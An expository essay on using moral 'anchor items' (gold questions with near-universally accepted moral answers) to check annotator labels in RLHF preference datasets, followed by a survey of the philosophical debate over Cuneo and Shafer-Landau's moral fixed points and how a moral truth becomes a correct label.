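# Moral claims almost everyone accepts as test items for checking value labels in preference data

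## Preference labels, known-answer questions and moral anchor items

A moral anchor item is a test question with a moral answer that nearly everyone accepts, for instance that it is wrong to torment someone for fun. The makers of a preference dataset, which is a collection of people's judgements about which of two AI responses is better, can mix such questions in with the ordinary ones and check whether people give the expected answers. (In test theory, the statistics of examinations, "anchor item" instead means a question that two versions of a test share.) The technique comes from image labelling, where known-answer questions are an old and fairly uncontroversial form of quality control. It is harder to apply to moral questions, and the first problem is the label itself.

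### From a person's choice to a reward model

Developers commonly shape a language model's answers with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with people comparing responses. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) represents each comparison as a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that is 1 if the first response is better and 0 if the second is. The person who supplies the label is called the annotator, though in some datasets another model supplies it.

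Annotators work from written criteria that vary widely. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, gave theirs one sentence, which asked for the response that was "safer (i.e., less likely to harm or offend society)". Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had one group of annotators check responses for ten named faults, including harmfulness, factual error, repetition and needless refusal. A second group gave the same responses a single overall score, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals lowered that score most and factual errors much less, which the overall scores alone would not have revealed. Commercial projects use far longer instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the online RLHF Book, puts the cost of such projects at hundreds of thousands or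 millions of dollars, and says that as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with fully open human preference data.

The records then serve to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r. In the standard formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the difference between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers the first response:

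P(response 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A response that leads by 2 has an 88% chance, and one that leads by 4 has a 98% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices probable, and a further round of training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

Wrong labels do the most damage on the clearest cases. Under the usual maximum-likelihood training, each record pulls on the gap between the two responses' scores with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice. If the model already scores the right response 4 points higher, a correct label pulls with a strength of 0.018 and a flipped one with 0.982, about 55 times as much. Errors on obvious questions therefore matter for training as well as for assessing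 annotators.

### Why a value label is hard to check

If two responses give different dates for a battle, a reader can check an encyclopedia to see which is better on that point. A value label is a judgement that depends on moral or other evaluative views, not only on facts or fluency, and there is usually no reference work to check those views against. Liu and colleagues note that each image has a correct label, whereas a comparison of two texts usually has no clearly correct one, and people's preferences differ. According to *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the RLHF Book, developers use preferences "when there is no right answer".

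Disagreement between annotators is therefore poor evidence that one of them made a mistake. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, separate annotation error (sloppiness, a misread instruction, a faulty interface) from legitimate variation in judgement. They point out that the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per item or reduce several judgements to a single label, so nobody can tell from the record which of the two occurred. Legitimate variation can also be systematic. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports an analysis that found stable differences between annotators even when they were deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It would be odd if people had settled habits of judgement about that but not about morals.

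Checking whether annotators give the same answer each time catches only some misleading preference labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that preference labels mean what developers take them to mean when annotators share an understanding of the criterion, hold stable views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Value-laden questions strain all of these conditions. Some annotators have no view on a question but answer it anyway, giving what survey researchers call non-attitudes. A consistency check will catch many of these answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues found a good deal of inconsistency in two real datasets. Other annotators consistently answer a different question from the one the developer had in mind. One reads "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and a third as something the user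 can act on. Each would give the same label again next month, so a consistency check would not reveal the difference.

### Gold items in ordinary labelling

*Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) credits Sorokin and Forsyth with describing, in 2008, a way to check image labels against a standard from outside the annotators. Researchers collect images with trusted annotations, secretly add them to the task, and use them to verify the annotators' work. Items like these, whose answers are settled in advance, are called gold items (also golden questions, honeypots or canaries).

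*Crowdsourcing scoring of immunohistochemistry images* (2016) describes a project that used test images with known answers to check contributors who were labelling images of stained tissue. Each contributor first took a quiz of five test images. Those who passed moved on to tasks of four unlabelled images and one test image, which looked the same to them. They could continue only while their accuracy on the test images was at least 60%. That accuracy served as an estimate of their accuracy on the unlabelled images.

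This works only if the known answers are right and contributors treat the gold items like the rest. Liu and colleagues similarly say that a gold item for preference data should have a highly certain answer and the same format as ordinary items. If opinion on an item splits evenly, a thoughtful choice looks the same as a random one. A conspicuous item measures how people behave when they know someone is watching. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) notes that making good gold items mostly takes expert time. A small set gives poor estimates of how good a worker is.

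*A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) mentions that known-answer questions can also be used to train workers by giving them feedback. This is harmless for tissue images, but with moral questions it would teach annotators the verdict the developer wants, and their later answers would no longer show what they would have thought on their own.

A simpler device is the instructed check, a question that tells the respondent which option to choose and so tests attention rather than moral judgment. Liu and colleagues made theirs by adding a line to an ordinary safety question, saying that this was an attention check and naming the response that would earn the bonus. In one question, a user wanted to make an ex feel bad through social media. Response 1 advised against it, and Response 2 listed ways to do it, including hurtful comments under the ex's recent pictures. In the version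 they print, the added line asked for Response 2. Without that line, Response 1 was correct, because the standing instruction was to pick the safer response.

Hosking and colleagues used a less obtrusive check that also needs no moral premise. They paired a normal response with one that a model had written for a different prompt, and annotators rated the mismatched response lower over 97% of the time.

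### A moral anchor item and a contested neighbour

An anchor item is a gold item whose fixed answer rests on a moral claim that nearly everyone accepts. The table below shows an invented sample anchor item on the left and an invented contested item on the right, both with the same instruction. A contested item is one on which careful, informed annotators disagree because their values differ.

| | Anchor item | Contested item |
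|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A new apprentice at my work is terrified of the dark. I lock him in the storeroom with the lights off, only because his panic makes me laugh. Am I doing anything wrong? | I am a comedian. One of my jokes mocks a religion, and I know that believers in the audience will be hurt by it. Am I doing anything wrong if I tell it? |
| Response 1 | Yes. You are terrifying him for nothing but a laugh, and a laugh does not justify that. Apologise to him and stop. | Yes. You know that the joke will hurt people in what they hold sacred, and you could get your laugh another way. Leave it out. |
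| Response 2 | No. It makes you laugh, and that is reason enough. He gets out in the end, so carry on. | No. People who come to a comedy show accept that any belief is open to mockery. Keep it in. |
| Instruction | Choose the response that gives the better answer to the user's moral question. Ignore style and length. | The same. |
| Fixed answer | Response 1 | None |

The word "only" in the anchor item rules out excuses such as a safety drill or a game that the apprentice has agreed to. The responses are similar in length and tone, so a preference for brevity will not determine the label. The instruction is to make a moral judgement, unlike the instructions in many real datasets. The safety questions that Liu and colleagues used include one from a bullied pupil who wants to bully back anonymously and one from a traveller who wants to smuggle weapons. These resemble anchor items in subject,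 but the users ask for help rather than a verdict, and the annotators had to say which response was safer.

The contested item differs from an uncertain one. Liu and colleagues' examples of questions without a clear answer include a choice between two competent short histories of the bed. Annotators may disagree about those because the responses differ so little. They disagree about the comedian because some give more weight to the hurt and others to the freedom to mock, and reading more closely will not resolve that disagreement.

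The dataset's makers need a justification for writing "Response 1" in the last row. With stained tissue, an expert can look again, and what is on the slide does not depend on what annotators think. For the apprentice item, there are roughly two possible justifications, agreement among people and the truth of the moral claim itself. Liu and colleagues relied on agreement when they chose their gold items. They used one reward model to pick out the pairs about which it was most certain, and another, trained on the dataset in question, gave the preferred response a probability above 0.9999. The fixed answer was in effect a forecast of what people would choose. Such items can catch careless workers, but they cannot show that people choose rightly, because the reward models themselves learned from preference labels. The philosophers Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau offer support for the appeal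 to truth. They hold that certain moral claims are fixed points, which any moral system for beings like us must contain.

### Four things an anchor item might check

Suppose the label on the apprentice item is Response 2. Something has gone wrong, but there are several quite different possible causes, and the fixed answer plays a different role in each.

The annotator may not have read the item. It can serve as an attention check as long as nearly every careful reader picks Response 1, whether or not the moral claim is true. Even an error theorist, a philosopher who holds that no claim of wrongness is true, could use it this way without contradiction.

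An annotator can also read every word and still misunderstand the instructions. In the item about the ex, the answer depends on what the instructions ask. If they ask which response is safer, the answer is Response 1. If they ask which is more helpful, an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "does what the user asked" will pick the list of cruelties without being cruel. A check on understanding therefore needs a fixed answer that follows from the instruction as written. If many attentive people fail it, the instruction is probably badly written.

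A third use is to check the stored labels rather than the annotators. Someone goes through an existing dataset, perhaps years after the annotators have left, finds items like the apprentice one, and compares their labels with the fixed answer. A wrong label may come from a misclick, from software that swapped the order of the responses, or from the step that merged several judgements. The truth of the moral claim matters a great deal here, because a label can be called incorrect, and not just unusual, only if the claim is true and settles which response is better under the criterion that applied at the time.

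Last, an anchor item is weak evidence of the annotator's own values, such as whether he minds that the apprentice is terrified. Someone who finds the prank hilarious but knows what the employer expects will choose Response 1 as quickly as anyone. Under the "safer" instruction he can even do so honestly, since the question is then about what would harm or offend society. A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because inattention, misunderstanding and a misclick all produce the same label as malice. The statistical models do not always distinguish these causes. Those of Liu and colleagues use one number between 0 and 1 to represent how committed an annotator is, and a conscientious annotator with abnormal values would get a low number.

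Attention, understanding, the stored label and values each need separate evidence, and an anchor item that works well for one may be useless for another. Each use also raises the questions of whether the fixed answer is justified, what justifies it if agreement alone is not enough, and what it implies about other cases. The apprentice and comedian items both weigh a laugh against someone's hurt, but it is far from obvious that a correct label on the first shows what the label on the second should be.

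## The claim that some moral truths are fixed points

Surveys can show whether nearly everyone would choose Response 1 for the apprentice item, but not whether they would be right. To show that, the dataset's makers need a true moral claim and some reason to believe it. *The moral fixed points* (Cuneo and Shafer-Landau 2014), published in *Philosophical Studies*, offers both, although it isn't about labelling. It defends moral nonnaturalism, the view that there are moral truths which natural facts (roughly, the facts that the sciences deal in) do not make true on their own. Philosophers largely gave up on this view in the mid-twentieth century, and its recent defenders still have to explain how anyone knows a moral truth if no scientific finding settles moral matters and people argue about them endlessly.

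Cuneo and Shafer-Landau argue that some moral truths follow from moral concepts themselves, so that anyone who fully understands what wrongness is can see from that understanding alone that torturing people for fun is wrong.

### The ten examples and their qualifications

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau count only substantive moral claims as fixed points. Such a claim condemns or recommends something in particular, unlike "one should do what is right". They give ten examples:

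- Killing a fellow person for recreation is wrong.
- Breaking a promise merely for convenience is wrong when someone is relying on it.
- Humiliating others simply for pleasure is wrong.
- Torturing people just because they have inconvenienced you is wrong.
- Imposing severe burdens on people simply because of how they look is wrong.
- Satisfying a mild desire is wrong if it means killing many innocent people.
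- Thanking a benefactor is morally admirable when the gift was a substantial sacrifice and the motive purely altruistic.
- There is some moral reason to help people in distress if helping is very easy and costs very little.
- If acting justly costs nothing, then, other things being equal, one should act justly.
- Other people's interests sometimes matter more, morally, than our own.

The claims about wrongness are narrow, mostly because they specify a poor motive. They do not cover someone who breaks a promise in order to take a child to hospital. The word "only" narrows the apprentice item in the same way. The list does not quite cover the apprentice, because he is terrified rather than humiliated, but Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also mention a broader claim that would: it is wrong to harm other rational agents merely for the pleasure of it. They think some of the ten claims may follow from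 more general fixed points like this one.

Every example has an unstated preface, "for beings like us, in worlds like ours". Beings like us are mortal, have bodies, feel pain, can reason and make friends, have some sympathy for each other, and do not lose all their memories every day. A world like ours sustains life and has roughly our laws of nature, and people do not pop in and out of existence. The preface rules out some strange counterexamples, such as creatures who could hardly rely on promises because they forget everything overnight, or who have little reason to fear torture because nothing can hurt them.

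The claims about wrongness are also all pro tanto. An act is pro tanto wrong if it is wrong as far as one consideration goes, though other considerations may outweigh it. This makes the claims easier to accept and harder to use, because an annotator has to judge a whole act and not one consideration. (How to get from one to the other is a matter for the next section.)

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau admit that their list is incomplete and may contain mistakes. They also say that a code must include a "sufficiently wide range" of the fixed points to count as a moral system, which is weaker than requiring all of them. Swinburne (2024), in *How to Define ‘Moral Realism’*, similarly defines a morally good action partly by its connection to a system of principles that includes "almost all" of certain fixed points. A few mistakes on the list will not much change where a philosopher draws the boundary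 between morality and etiquette or prudence. But an anchor item usually depends on a single claim, so a dataset's makers need to be confident about that claim.

### How a moral claim could be true because of its concepts

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau rely on an account of concepts that they trace from Aristotle to Frege. On this account, a concept is an abstract way of thinking about things, distinct from a word or an idea in somebody's head. Many people can share a concept, and it would exist even if nobody used it. Concepts combine into propositions, the things that people believe or doubt. Each concept has an essence, which makes it the concept it is and determines what it applies to. The concept of being wrong could therefore only have been about wrongness, even though the English word "wrong" could have meant "left-handed".

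They call the proposition that x is F a conceptual truth if the essence of the concept F guarantees that whatever falls under the concept x also falls under F. With "slaughtering a person for fun" as x and "wrong" as F, the claim is that the nature of the concept of wrongness guarantees that nothing in a world like ours could be a case of slaughtering a person for fun without being wrong. No separate moral fact has to exist to make the proposition true.

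Conceptual truths in this sense can be informative and hard to spot. One of their examples is that a justified true belief may fall short of knowledge, which was far from evident before 1963 even though no observation was necessary to discover it. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a justified true belief about the time, but he does not know the time.

One difficulty is that the fixed points depend on facts about human beings, such as that we die and feel pain, and these facts do not seem to be part of the concept of wrongness. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reply by borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Kit Fine, between what belongs to a thing's essence directly and what belongs to it through a chain of other essences. The concept of wrongness applies only to the behaviour of rational agents, who can form intentions and act on them. Ordinary human beings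 necessarily fit that description, and they are mortal, have bodies and feel pain. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau suggest that this chain gives the concept of wrongness implications for creatures like us.

They present the chain as an illustration and concede that it does not prove that any fixed point is a conceptual truth. The chain runs from wrongness to beings who can be slaughtered, but it leaves out the most important link, why slaughtering them for fun must be wrong.

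Cuneo and Shafer-Landau describe four marks of a conceptual truth and argue, without offering a proof, that the fixed points have all of them. A conceptual truth is necessary, so it could not have been false. It has framework status, meaning that it helps determine what subject people are talking about. (If someone discusses theology but rejects "God is a perfect being", we have good reason to think he is using a different concept of God.) Denying it bewilders people who understand its concepts. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau cite Sharon Street, a prominent critic of moral realism, who wrote that it seems "almost crazy" to deny that slaughtering a baby in front of its captive mother is wrong. Finally, people can know a conceptual truth just by understanding its concepts, without observation.

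Some of these marks are better evidence than others. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau claim only that the fixed points are necessary if they are true, and knowable through understanding if anyone can know them, so neither mark helps show that they are true. Bewilderment is easy to observe, but a neighbour who sincerely denied that trees exist would also bewilder people, and "there are trees" is not a conceptual truth. Framework status is more useful for labelling. If a code that permits slaughter for fun is not a moral code, then an annotator who applies it is not following an instruction to make a moral judgement.

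### What is supposed to be wrong with people who deny a fixed point

If the fixed points are conceptual truths, something must be amiss in the understanding of anyone who denies them. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau imagine a nihilist who sincerely denies them all. He has no odd factual beliefs, and he need not be a monster. He may hate cruelty, and killing a child may even seem wrong to him, but he denies that it is wrong. They say that he has a "conceptual deficiency", which can take four forms:

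- He does not have the concept of wrongness.
- He has the concept but grasps it inadequately, and fails to see that it applies to some of the clearest cases.
- His grasp of it is confused. He may think, for instance, that nothing done to outsiders, such as people conquered in battle, can be wrong.
- Something in his psychology or situation stops him from appreciating or acknowledging what plainly follows from the concept.

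The fourth and last form includes people who are deeply impressed by the philosopher J. L. Mackie's arguments that objective moral values would be too strange to exist. It also includes Hermann Göring, who justified the slaughter he ordered by appealing to his love of his people. This grouping is a little odd. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau explain that someone with a conceptual deficiency need not be muddled or stupid, and may also have serious moral failings. This makes the accusation less insulting but also less informative, because nearly any explanation of why someone denies a fixed point will fit the fourth form.

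The confusion about outsiders matters most in practice. An annotator who thinks cruelty to foreigners is not wrong would probably still answer the apprentice item correctly, since nothing in it suggests the apprentice is foreign. To detect this confusion, the dataset's makers would have to vary the victim and keep the rest of the item the same.

### The argument from disagreement

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau use the idea of conceptual deficiency mainly to reply to a familiar argument against moral realism. People have long disagreed about morals, often after careful thought. Some philosophers conclude that there are probably no moral truths. Others conclude that, even if there are, so much disagreement leaves nobody justified in claiming to know them.

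The reply begins with the claim that only disagreement between people who are competent to judge a question casts doubt on the answer. Tens of millions of people reject the scientific consensus that the Earth is more than 7,000 years old, but that does not give geologists a reason to doubt it.

Next comes a factual claim. According to Cuneo and Shafer-Landau there is no widespread disagreement about the fixed points among competent people, and the fixed points have won nearly universal endorsement across times and cultures. (They do not present survey evidence for this; a later section examines what there is.)

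They then make the much stronger claim that fully competent people *cannot* disagree about the fixed points. If these are conceptual truths, anyone who rejects one has a conceptual deficiency and so is not fully competent. The same would hold for imaginary people reasoning in ideal conditions, because fully competent people are disposed to affirm the fixed points sincerely when they think about them. Disagreement therefore cannot undermine this core of moral belief.

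To explain why some people reject the fixed points, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau mention bias, prejudice, irrationality, ignorance of the facts, limited imagination and, in the nihilist's case, unsound philosophical arguments.

This argument works as a reply to someone who already accepts that the fixed points are conceptual truths, but it is circular as a reason to accept that they are. If denying a fixed point is enough to make a person incompetent, competent people will agree by definition, so their agreement is not evidence. The makers of a preference dataset could easily make the same mistake by removing every annotator who failed the anchor items and then citing the remaining annotators' full agreement with the fixed answers as evidence for those answers. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are fairly open about this limit. They say they have not shown that the nihilist's response is mistaken or defended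 the account of concepts on which their argument rests.

They also concede that the argument does not protect belief in moral claims that are not fixed points. They hope that people can reach further moral knowledge by ordinary inference from the fixed points, but leave open how much. Beliefs about the comedian's joke about religion are among those the argument does not protect. Two people can both fully understand wrongness and still disagree about whether he should tell it.

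### Agreement that evolution might explain

Another challenge is that agreement about the fixed points, even if it exists, is not evidence that they are true. Natural selection plausibly favoured people who looked after their families, kept their word and condemned those who harmed others, because these tendencies helped them survive and reproduce, whether or not the corresponding moral beliefs were true. If the true morality could have been almost anything, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to it.

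Cuneo and Shafer-Landau argue that any moral system for beings like us has to include the fixed points, so there was never a vast range of possible moralities, and evolution didn't have to lead us to the right one by luck. A critic could reply that evolution also shaped our sense of which claims are conceptual truths. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think this unlikely, because classifying propositions as conceptual truths is very abstract and far removed from survival. They regard the ability to do it as a by-product of general reasoning, like the ability to do set theory.

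That may well be right about the classifying, but it is less convincing about bewilderment, which is part of their evidence that the fixed points are conceptual truths. We would expect natural selection to have produced horror at the killing of a baby, and someone who feels that horror will be baffled by a person who denies that the killing is wrong.

### "If anything is wrong"

In *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, Evers and Streumer (2016) allow that a code without the fixed points might not be a moral code, but they deny that this makes the fixed points true. For example, a Christian may believe that God rewards benevolence, and may think that a faith without this belief would not be Christianity. It does not follow that there is a God who rewards benevolence. At most it follows that if God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence.

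They argue that the concept of wrongness likewise establishes only that if anything is wrong, then slaughtering a person for fun is wrong. Error theorists can accept this and still deny that anything is wrong, so they make no conceptual mistake, even if they are mistaken about the world. Streumer has himself defended an error theory about all normative judgements, but he has also argued that nobody can believe the theory, and he accordingly does not believe it himself.

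Cuneo and Shafer-Landau might reply that "unmarried men are bachelors" is a conceptual truth without any "if". Evers and Streumer agree, but point out that being a bachelor and being an unmarried man are the same thing, so the existence of unmarried men guarantees that there are bachelors. Slaughter can be wrong only if wrongness exists, and the existence of slaughter does not guarantee that.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could insist that if a recreational slaughter occurs, the concept of wrongness is enough to guarantee that it is wrong. Evers and Streumer answer by imagining an "anti-moralist". He lacks our concept of wrongness but has another, "wrong-anti", which plays the same part in his life. Judging that an act is wrong-anti tends to motivate him to avoid it, and he tends to blame people who do not care. But he regards it as a conceptual truth that *stopping* a recreational slaughter is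 wrong-anti. Most nonnaturalists would say that wrongness really exists and wrongness-anti does not. But if the right concept and the right natural facts are enough to make an act wrong, the anti-moralist can claim the same for his own concept, and it is hard to see in what sense ours is the correct one.

I think a reader would naturally have this worry about any truth that is supposed to follow from concepts alone, and the examples in the 2014 paper tend to confirm it.

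Cuneo and Shafer-Landau give three examples of uncontroversial conceptual truths that mix moral or religious concepts with natural ones: values are not sandwiches, no promise is a quark, and God is a conscious being if God exists. The first two are negative, and the third is conditional. None is an example of a concept guaranteeing that something in the world is wrong, holy, or valuable.

The "if" is a serious problem for nonnaturalists, because without conceptual truths they have to go back to positing nonnatural moral facts. It is a much smaller problem for the makers of a dataset, who have to assume that at least some acts are wrong. Most of them will assume this without hesitation, but Evers and Streumer's argument implies that it does not follow from the concept of wrongness.

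### Are error theorists missing anything?

Ingram (2015), in *The Moral Fixed Points*, is sympathetic to nonnaturalism but thinks Cuneo and Shafer-Landau misdescribe their opponents. Error theorists and nonnaturalists agree that calling an act wrong means ascribing a nonnatural property to it. They disagree about whether any such property exists, which is a question of metaphysics. So error theorists neither lack the concept of wrongness nor misunderstand it, and the only remaining accusation is that they fail to appreciate what it implies. Ingram says this accusation needs independent support, since otherwise it is just a device for saving the theory.

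The support Ingram finds in the 2014 paper is an objection about method. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think it is a mistake to reject something as evident as the wrongness of recreational slaughter because of a highly controversial metaphysical premise. Ingram replies that philosophers do this all the time. Some deny that time is real, that people have free will or that they have stable characters, all of which seem evident to most people. On his account, an error theorist can start with their moral intuitions, make them consistent and look for a theory that vindicates them. If the theory fails, they revise it. If they can find no acceptable version, they conclude that the intuitions were mistaken and explain why. They may make mistakes along the way, but the procedure is reasonable.

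Kyriacou (2017), in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency*, defends the fixed points against Ingram. He objects that Ingram offers no other explanation of the four marks, though he acknowledges that Evers and Streumer do. They say that an error theorist can accept that the fixed points would be necessary if true, and knowable through understanding if knowable at all. They add that the error theorist can explain the bewilderment by how emotionally hard error theory is to accept.

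According to Kyriacou, error theorists grasp intuitively, like everyone else, that torturing children for fun is wrong, and resist acknowledging it only when they reflect on it as philosophers. He calls this a "meta-conceptual" deficiency and suggests that intellectual vices, such as a narrow-minded insistence on a sparse, scientific picture of the world, may be partly responsible. A callous or sadistic person, by contrast, might fail to see that such torture is wrong because of his moral vices.

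This concedes a good deal to Ingram. If error theorists apply moral concepts reliably and go wrong only in their theories about them, the dispute is about whether those theories are sound, and calling the error "meta-conceptual" does not help settle it. Ingram returned to the subject in 2018 and argued that a charge of intellectual vice without evidence is no better than name-calling. He saw little hope of finding enough evidence to defend the fixed points.

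Both sides would still expect an error theorist to do well on anchor items. He knows which acts other people call wrong, and if Kyriacou is right, he is inclined to judge them wrong himself, so his answers would not reveal his philosophical views.

### Content, consistency and reasons to care

Kyriacou (2018), in *From Moral Fixed Points to Epistemic Fixed Points*, lists David Copp among the critics of the proposal. In a chapter published the same year, Copp asks whether there are any substantive moral conceptual truths. The Open Question Argument gives many nonnaturalists a long-standing reason to doubt that there are. It holds that one can sensibly ask whether an act is wrong however one describes it in natural terms, so wrongness cannot be identical to any natural property. But if the concept of wrongness settles that slaughter for fun is wrong, at least one of these questions is not open.

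Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reply that nonnaturalists do not need every such question to be open, because they can take proposed definitions one at a time. If someone says that being wrong just is causing great pain, they need only point out that an act might cause great pain without being wrong, as surgery did before anaesthetics. The fixed points do not define wrongness, so they cannot be refuted this way. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also appeal to Philippa Foot's argument that the concept of rudeness limits what can count as rude, and they think that wrongness has similar limits. This removes an objection from their own side, but it does not show that the limits include any particular item on their list.

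Claims that seem undeniable can also conflict with each other. Population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people exist, contains several principles that are each very hard to reject but seem unable to all be true. If all of them were fixed points, moral thought would contain a contradiction, and the theory would give error theorists an argument rather than remove one. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau can answer that at least one of the principles is not a fixed point, since they never claimed that people cannot be mistaken about the list. But this answer implies that a claim can seem undeniable and still be false. That risk is greatest for sweeping principles, which is a reason to base anchor items on narrow claims, such as the wrongness of tormenting an apprentice for a laugh. It is hard to think of a plausible moral claim that conflicts with that one.

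Cuneo and Shafer-Landau ask why anyone should care about the fixed points, even if they are true. They imagine a rival code, "schmorality", which leaves out some central fixed points. They decline to explain why anyone should prefer morality to it because, they say, every kind of moral realist has the same problem. In 2016, David Killoren argued that the fixed points give us no reason to care about morality and are therefore normatively irrelevant, and that this result is odd enough to count against the theory. *Moral Fixed Points, Rationality and the ‘Why Be Moral?’ Question* is a reply to Killoren.

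Annotators don't need to answer this question. If they are instructed to judge which response gives the better moral answer, they have a reason to apply morality rather than schmorality, whether or not they care about either. The question matters more to the developer who wrote the instruction and wants a model to act on the resulting labels.

### From concepts to essences

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau have since developed the view with John Bengson in a book, *The Moral Universe* (2024). They introduce the fixed points in chapter 4, together with an "essentialist thesis", and argue in chapter 5 that the fixed points are conceptual truths. According to their draft introduction, the essentialist thesis is roughly that the moral status of certain kinds of act is part of what those acts are, rather than an accidental feature of them. On this view, wrongness belongs to the nature of slaughtering people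 for fun.

The 2014 paper based the guarantee on the essence of a concept. The book extends it to the acts themselves, and to moral facts as well as moral truths. Conceptual truth still has its own chapter, which covers framework status, "two types of conceptual deficiency" and the diagnosis of the nihilist, and includes "a plea for humility". But in the introduction, Bengson and colleagues first say that some moral truths and facts are essential, and then add that these also satisfy plausible accounts of conceptual truth and of "real definition" (the definition of a thing rather than a word). This order suggests that less now depends on conceptual truth than in 2014.

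The change makes one of Evers and Streumer's conclusions less damaging. They had argued that, without conceptual truths, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau would have to accept nonnatural moral facts. The 2014 paper treated such facts as optional, but Bengson and colleagues call their position a "heavyweight" nonnaturalism and accept the metaphysics that goes with it. The change will not persuade an error theorist, because if he doubts that wrongness exists, he will also doubt that it is part of the nature of any act. He can accept the claim about essences only on the condition that wrongness exists, as easily as he can do so with the claim about concepts.

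In 2014 the concept of wrongness explained both why a fixed point is true and how people know it, since understanding the concept was supposed to be enough. If the nature of the act explains why the claim is true, we still need an explanation of how people recognise that nature. Bengson and colleagues leave the dimensions of morality that are neither metaphysical nor normative to a separate book, *Grasping Morality*. The programme of Harvard University's *Exploring The Moral Universe* (2025), a two-day workshop on the first book, listed a talk by Sarah McGrath on the epistemology of the fixed points and Matt Bedke's "Moral Essence: A God of the Gaps?"

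## From a true moral claim to a correct label

Suppose Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right that tormenting people merely for pleasure is wrong, whether because of the concept of wrongness or because of the nature of the act. This alone does not entitle the makers of a preference dataset to write "Response 1" beside the apprentice item. The moral claim is about a kind of act, and the label is about which of two texts is better. To get from one to the other, they need something like this argument:

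1. It is pro tanto wrong to torment someone merely for fun.
2. The user who locks up the apprentice is tormenting someone merely for fun.
3. Nothing else about the situation outweighs that wrong, so he is acting wrongly overall.
4. Response 1 gives this verdict, Response 2 gives the opposite one, and they do not otherwise differ in any way that matters under the instruction.
5. The instruction is to choose the response that gives the better answer to the user's moral question.
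6. So Response 1 is the correct choice.
7. So an annotator who chooses Response 2 has made a mistake.

The first five lines are premises, and small doubts about them add up. Someone who is 99% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, can be only about 95% sure that all five are true. The debate about fixed points concerns the first premise, which is probably the least doubtful of the five for the apprentice item.

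### Applying the claim to a case

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau use the example of a sadistic senior colleague who publicly humiliates a junior one to show how a general moral claim applies to a particular act. His behaviour is wrong partly because of ordinary facts, such as the humiliation it causes, and partly because there is a moral standard against humiliating people simply for pleasure.

The general claim has to be unconditional to support a conclusion about a particular action. Evers and Streumer imagine that Fred is slaughtering someone for recreation. If such slaughter is wrong, it follows that Fred's action is wrong. But if the concept of wrongness guarantees only that such slaughter is wrong *if anything is*, we also need the premise that some things are wrong to conclude that Fred's action is wrong.

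Particularists, who doubt that general moral standards exist or are useful, can skip the general claim and start from the judgement that locking up this apprentice is wrong. McPherson (2009) allows a similar substitution in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism* when he discusses the claim that torturing innocent children just for fun is wrong. A single judgement is enough for one label, but a dataset's makers would have to justify every new item separately, whereas a general claim can support any number of items about different victims and different cruelties.

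People can also accept the general claim but disagree about whether a case falls under it. The philosopher Bernard Gert, in *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, lists this among the reasons why informed and impartial people sometimes cannot resolve a moral disagreement. They may differ, for example, about whether an act counts as deceiving or killing. An annotator who thinks that a few minutes in a dark storeroom is a prank rather than torment accepts the first premise but rejects the second. The word "terrified" in the prompt makes his reading less plausible, but the prompt would be a better anchor item if it also gave the length of the confinement.

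### Why a pro tanto wrong does not settle the verdict

Breaking a promise is pro tanto wrong, yet Gert observes that everyone accepts breaking a trivial promise in order to help an injured person. To decide whether an exception like this is justified, he proposes a procedure with two steps. One first describes the act by answering ten questions:

- Which moral rule does it violate?
- Which harms does it cause, avoid or prevent?
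- What does the victim believe and want?
- Does either party have special duties to the other?
- What goods does anyone gain?
- Does the act prevent someone else's violation of a rule?
- Does it punish one?
- Is there a morally better alternative?
- Is the agent acting intentionally, or only knowingly?
- Is it an emergency?

One then compares what would happen if everyone knew that acts of this kind were allowed with what would happen if everyone knew they were forbidden.

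The apprentice prompt gives enough detail to answer several of these questions. The user causes pain (which for Gert includes anxiety) and takes away someone's freedom, he does it on purpose, and all he gains is a laugh. But annotators have to imagine some of the other answers. In particular, the word "only" describes the user's motive, and an act can have good effects that were not anyone's motive for it. If the workshop were full of poisonous fumes and the storeroom were the only safe place, the apprentice might be better off in there, even though the user put him there for a laugh. Few annotators will think of fumes, but more of them might think that rough treatment toughens apprentices up.

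Cuneo and Shafer-Landau suggest a way to avoid this problem. They describe the claim that it is wrong to harm other rational agents merely for the pleasure of it as "possibly indefeasible", which means that perhaps nothing could outweigh the wrong. If so, the third premise follows from the first two. But they do not argue for this, and it is easier to add a sentence to the prompt (for instance, that the apprentice now sleeps badly and nobody has benefited) than to rely on the claim being indefeasible.

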